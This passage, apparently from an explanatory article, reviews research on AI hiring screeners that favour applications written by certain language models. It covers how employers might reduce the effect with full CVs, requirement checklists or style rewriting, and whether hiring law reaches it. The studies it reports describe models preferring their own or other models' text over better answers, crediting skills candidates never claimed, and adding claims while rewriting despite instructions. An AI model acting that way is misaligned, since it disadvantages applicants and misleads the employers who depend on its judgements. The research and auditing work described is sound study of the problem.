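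$$\text{bias score}=\sum_{w=1}^{11}\left|\bar g_w\right|.$$

A screener that ranked the eleven writers in the same order every time would score $2\times(5+4+3+2+1)=30$. One that ranked them at random would score about 1, because chance differences don't cancel out completely.

When the nine screeners read only the letter, their results ranged only from 9.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most neutral, to 11.2 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most biased. When they also had the CV, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell to 6.3 and became the most neutral, while DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 10.7 to 14.9 and became the most biased. An employer that relied on the letter-only results would have avoided Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most neutral model in the more realistic test.

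Ranks do not show the size of a difference, so a high bias score may not mean that many candidates lose interviews. Pagan and colleagues also calculated how much of the explainable variation in each screener's scores was due to the writer. For letters alone, the two measures give different results. GPT-4o-mini was in the middle of the ranking by bias score and Gemini 3.5 Flash was at the bottom, but the writer accounted for 18.8% of this variation for GPT-4o-mini and only 7.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With the CV present, Gemini 3.5 Flash is the most neutral and DeepSeek V3.2 the least on both measures, which makes that result more dependable.

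With both documents, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored better-matched candidates 2.36 points higher than worse-matched ones, the widest gap of any screener, so its neutrality did not come from careless scoring. On this evidence, an employer could reduce the preference without losing accuracy.

The researchers also advise employers to keep the tools that write applications separate from the tools that screen them, and give DeepSeek V3.2 as an example of the risk. This is an odd example because the letters DeepSeek V3.2 overrated most were written by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, so avoiding DeepSeek's own writing tools would not have removed that preference.

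Employers can't rely on the most capable model to reduce the preference either. In tests of 20 models, Yang and colleagues found that greater ability often went with more self-preference or had no relation to it. A ranking of screeners applies only to the versions tested, so an employer would have to check again after each update. An employer that buys finished screening software may not be able to choose the model at all.

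### Supplying the CV, or dropping the letter

Supplying the full CV with the letter weakens most screeners' preferences between writers, though it didn't help with DeepSeek V3.2. An employer that already has the CV can easily make this change, which also gives the screener better evidence about the candidate. Nobody has tested the equivalent change in the résumé experiment, which would be to show the screener the rest of Joan's résumé along with her summary.

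An employer could go further and stop asking for cover letters. In the audit, better-matched candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than worse-matched ones with the CV alone, and 2.12 points higher with both documents. Adding a model-written letter seems to have made the two groups slightly harder to tell apart.

However, that comparison favours a screener that reads only the CV, because the researchers formed the groups from the CVs. The letters also could add little, because models wrote them from the CVs. An employer that drops the letter loses what a real applicant might explain in it, such as a career break or why she wants to leave wholesale for a charity.

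Dropping the letter also moves the problem to the CV, which applicants can also have a model rewrite. The audit didn't test this, because all its CVs were human-written.

### Checking qualifications against a list

The employer can give the screener a list of requirements and ask whether the application shows each one, instead of asking for an overall judgement. For Joan's job, the list might include payroll, VAT returns and month-end close. A polished sentence should then earn no more credit than a plain one that reports the same fact.

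Roy and colleagues tested how well models do this for 14 jobs. For each job they made 15 versions of a résumé, with up to three preferred qualifications added or up to three required ones removed. One version, for example, omitted a software engineer's work with SQL, a database language the job required. Four models then labelled each qualification as present, absent or unclear.

All four models reliably detected added qualifications but were much less reliable at detecting missing ones. When three required qualifications were missing, the detection rate ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One reason may be that models infer skills from experience, for example that an experienced engineer knows SQL even if the résumé never mentions it. An employer using MiniMax-M3 would often give candidates credit for skills they hadn't claimed.

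In the study, scores from 0 to 100 also responded to changes in qualifications more reliably than decisions to shortlist or reject. MiniMax-M3 lowered the engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, yet it shortlisted that version every time. In comparisons of two résumés, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. An employer whose screener compares applications in pairs should therefore show it each pair in both orders.

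Roy and colleagues didn't compare human-written with AI-written text, so their results show how accurate a list is but not whether it reduces the preference. In the closest test, Yang and colleagues had models compare answers one aspect at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. They measured self-preference on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equally good, which would miss any preference that all the models share. The questions were general, such as how to clean a showerhead, so the effect on job applications could differ.

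A list of requirements won't stop a writer model from copying phrases such as "month-end close" out of the advertisement. The employer could reduce this risk by making the screener cite a particular job or certificate in the CV for each requirement. That takes more work to set up, and any strength the employer didn't list wouldn't count.

### Rewriting every application in one style

If a screener reacts to style, the employer could have a model rewrite all the applications in the same style before the screener sees them. Tests outside hiring suggest that this can help but can also backfire.

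In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their reasoning. Each model then judged its own answer against another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right, so preferring its own answer was clearly a mistake.

Replacing just two words in AI judges' own answers with synonyms made the judges worse at recognising those answers and more willing to choose the correct answer. Human readers rated the altered and original versions as equally good, so the change had not simply made the text worse. The judges also reacted more strongly to altered words in their own answers than in other models' answers.

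The researchers then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, but the judges favoured their own wrong answers more than before. Mahbub and Feng suggest that once both answers sounded alike, the judges chose the one they agreed with.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that changing the style of answers only partly reduces self-preference. Rewriting answers in a humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B's self-preference score from 8.4% to 5.9%, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-72B from 2.0% to 1.2%. The researchers suggest that the content of the answers may account for some of the remaining preference.

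A summary of Joan's career has no correct answer for the screener to agree with, so the paraphrasing result may not apply to hiring. But rewriting wouldn't add any facts she left out of her own version.

The larger drawback is that the employer would be judging words the applicant never wrote. In Xu and colleagues' revision test, some models added claims even though their instructions forbade it. Joan could get an interview on a false basis if a rewriting model credited her with "strategic" financial management, or lose the job if it left out her VAT experience. For jobs that involve writing, rewriting would also remove evidence the employer needs of how well the applicant writes. Pagan and colleagues suggest studying whether writer models could produce more neutral text in the first place, but they haven't tested this.

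### Whether the law covers it

Laws on hiring algorithms mostly deal with discrimination between groups of people. Pagan and colleagues note that several jurisdictions now require regular audits for demographic bias, and New York City's requirement is the best known. These audits compare how often a tool selects people from different protected groups, so they could entirely miss a preference for applications written by certain AI models, which is not based on group membership.

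The preference would show up in an audit comparing groups only if one group used the favoured models more than another. In the earlier example, half the applicants use AI and have a 49% chance of being shortlisted, compared with 31% for the rest. If there were equal numbers of men and women, and 60% of the men but only 40% of the women used AI, about 42% of the men and 38% of the women would be shortlisted. An auditor might notice that difference, but couldn't tell from the figures that the screener's preference for AI-written text caused it. If men and women used AI at the same rate, their shortlisting rates would be equal, but non-users would still be at a disadvantage.

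The EU's AI Act is broader. It classes hiring tools as high-risk, so they must be assessed against the law's requirements. Pagan and colleagues see this as a "hook" that regulators could use to require tests for preferences between writer models, but they say current guidance doesn't address the issue. An amendment has postponed the duties for hiring tools until December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

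Xu and colleagues want regulators to recognise self-preference as a separate kind of algorithmic bias. They suggest that the law could make organisations disclose whether they use AI to screen résumés and what safeguards they have, and that outside auditors could measure self-preference. Disclosure would help Joan decide whether to have a model polish her summary. But if organisations also had to name the model, applicants could use the same one to write their applications, and any self-preference would then affect more of the screening results.

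The effectiveness of an audit requirement would also depend on what the auditors measured. If they measured only the selection gap, an employer could improve its result by adding two models that choose at random to a good screener, so the auditors would need to test accuracy too. Pagan and colleagues recommend repeating their audit regularly because preferences change as developers update their models. Auditors would also have to give the screener the same documents the employer gives it. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most neutral screener in the full test, but a test on letters alone would have ranked it the worst of the nine.
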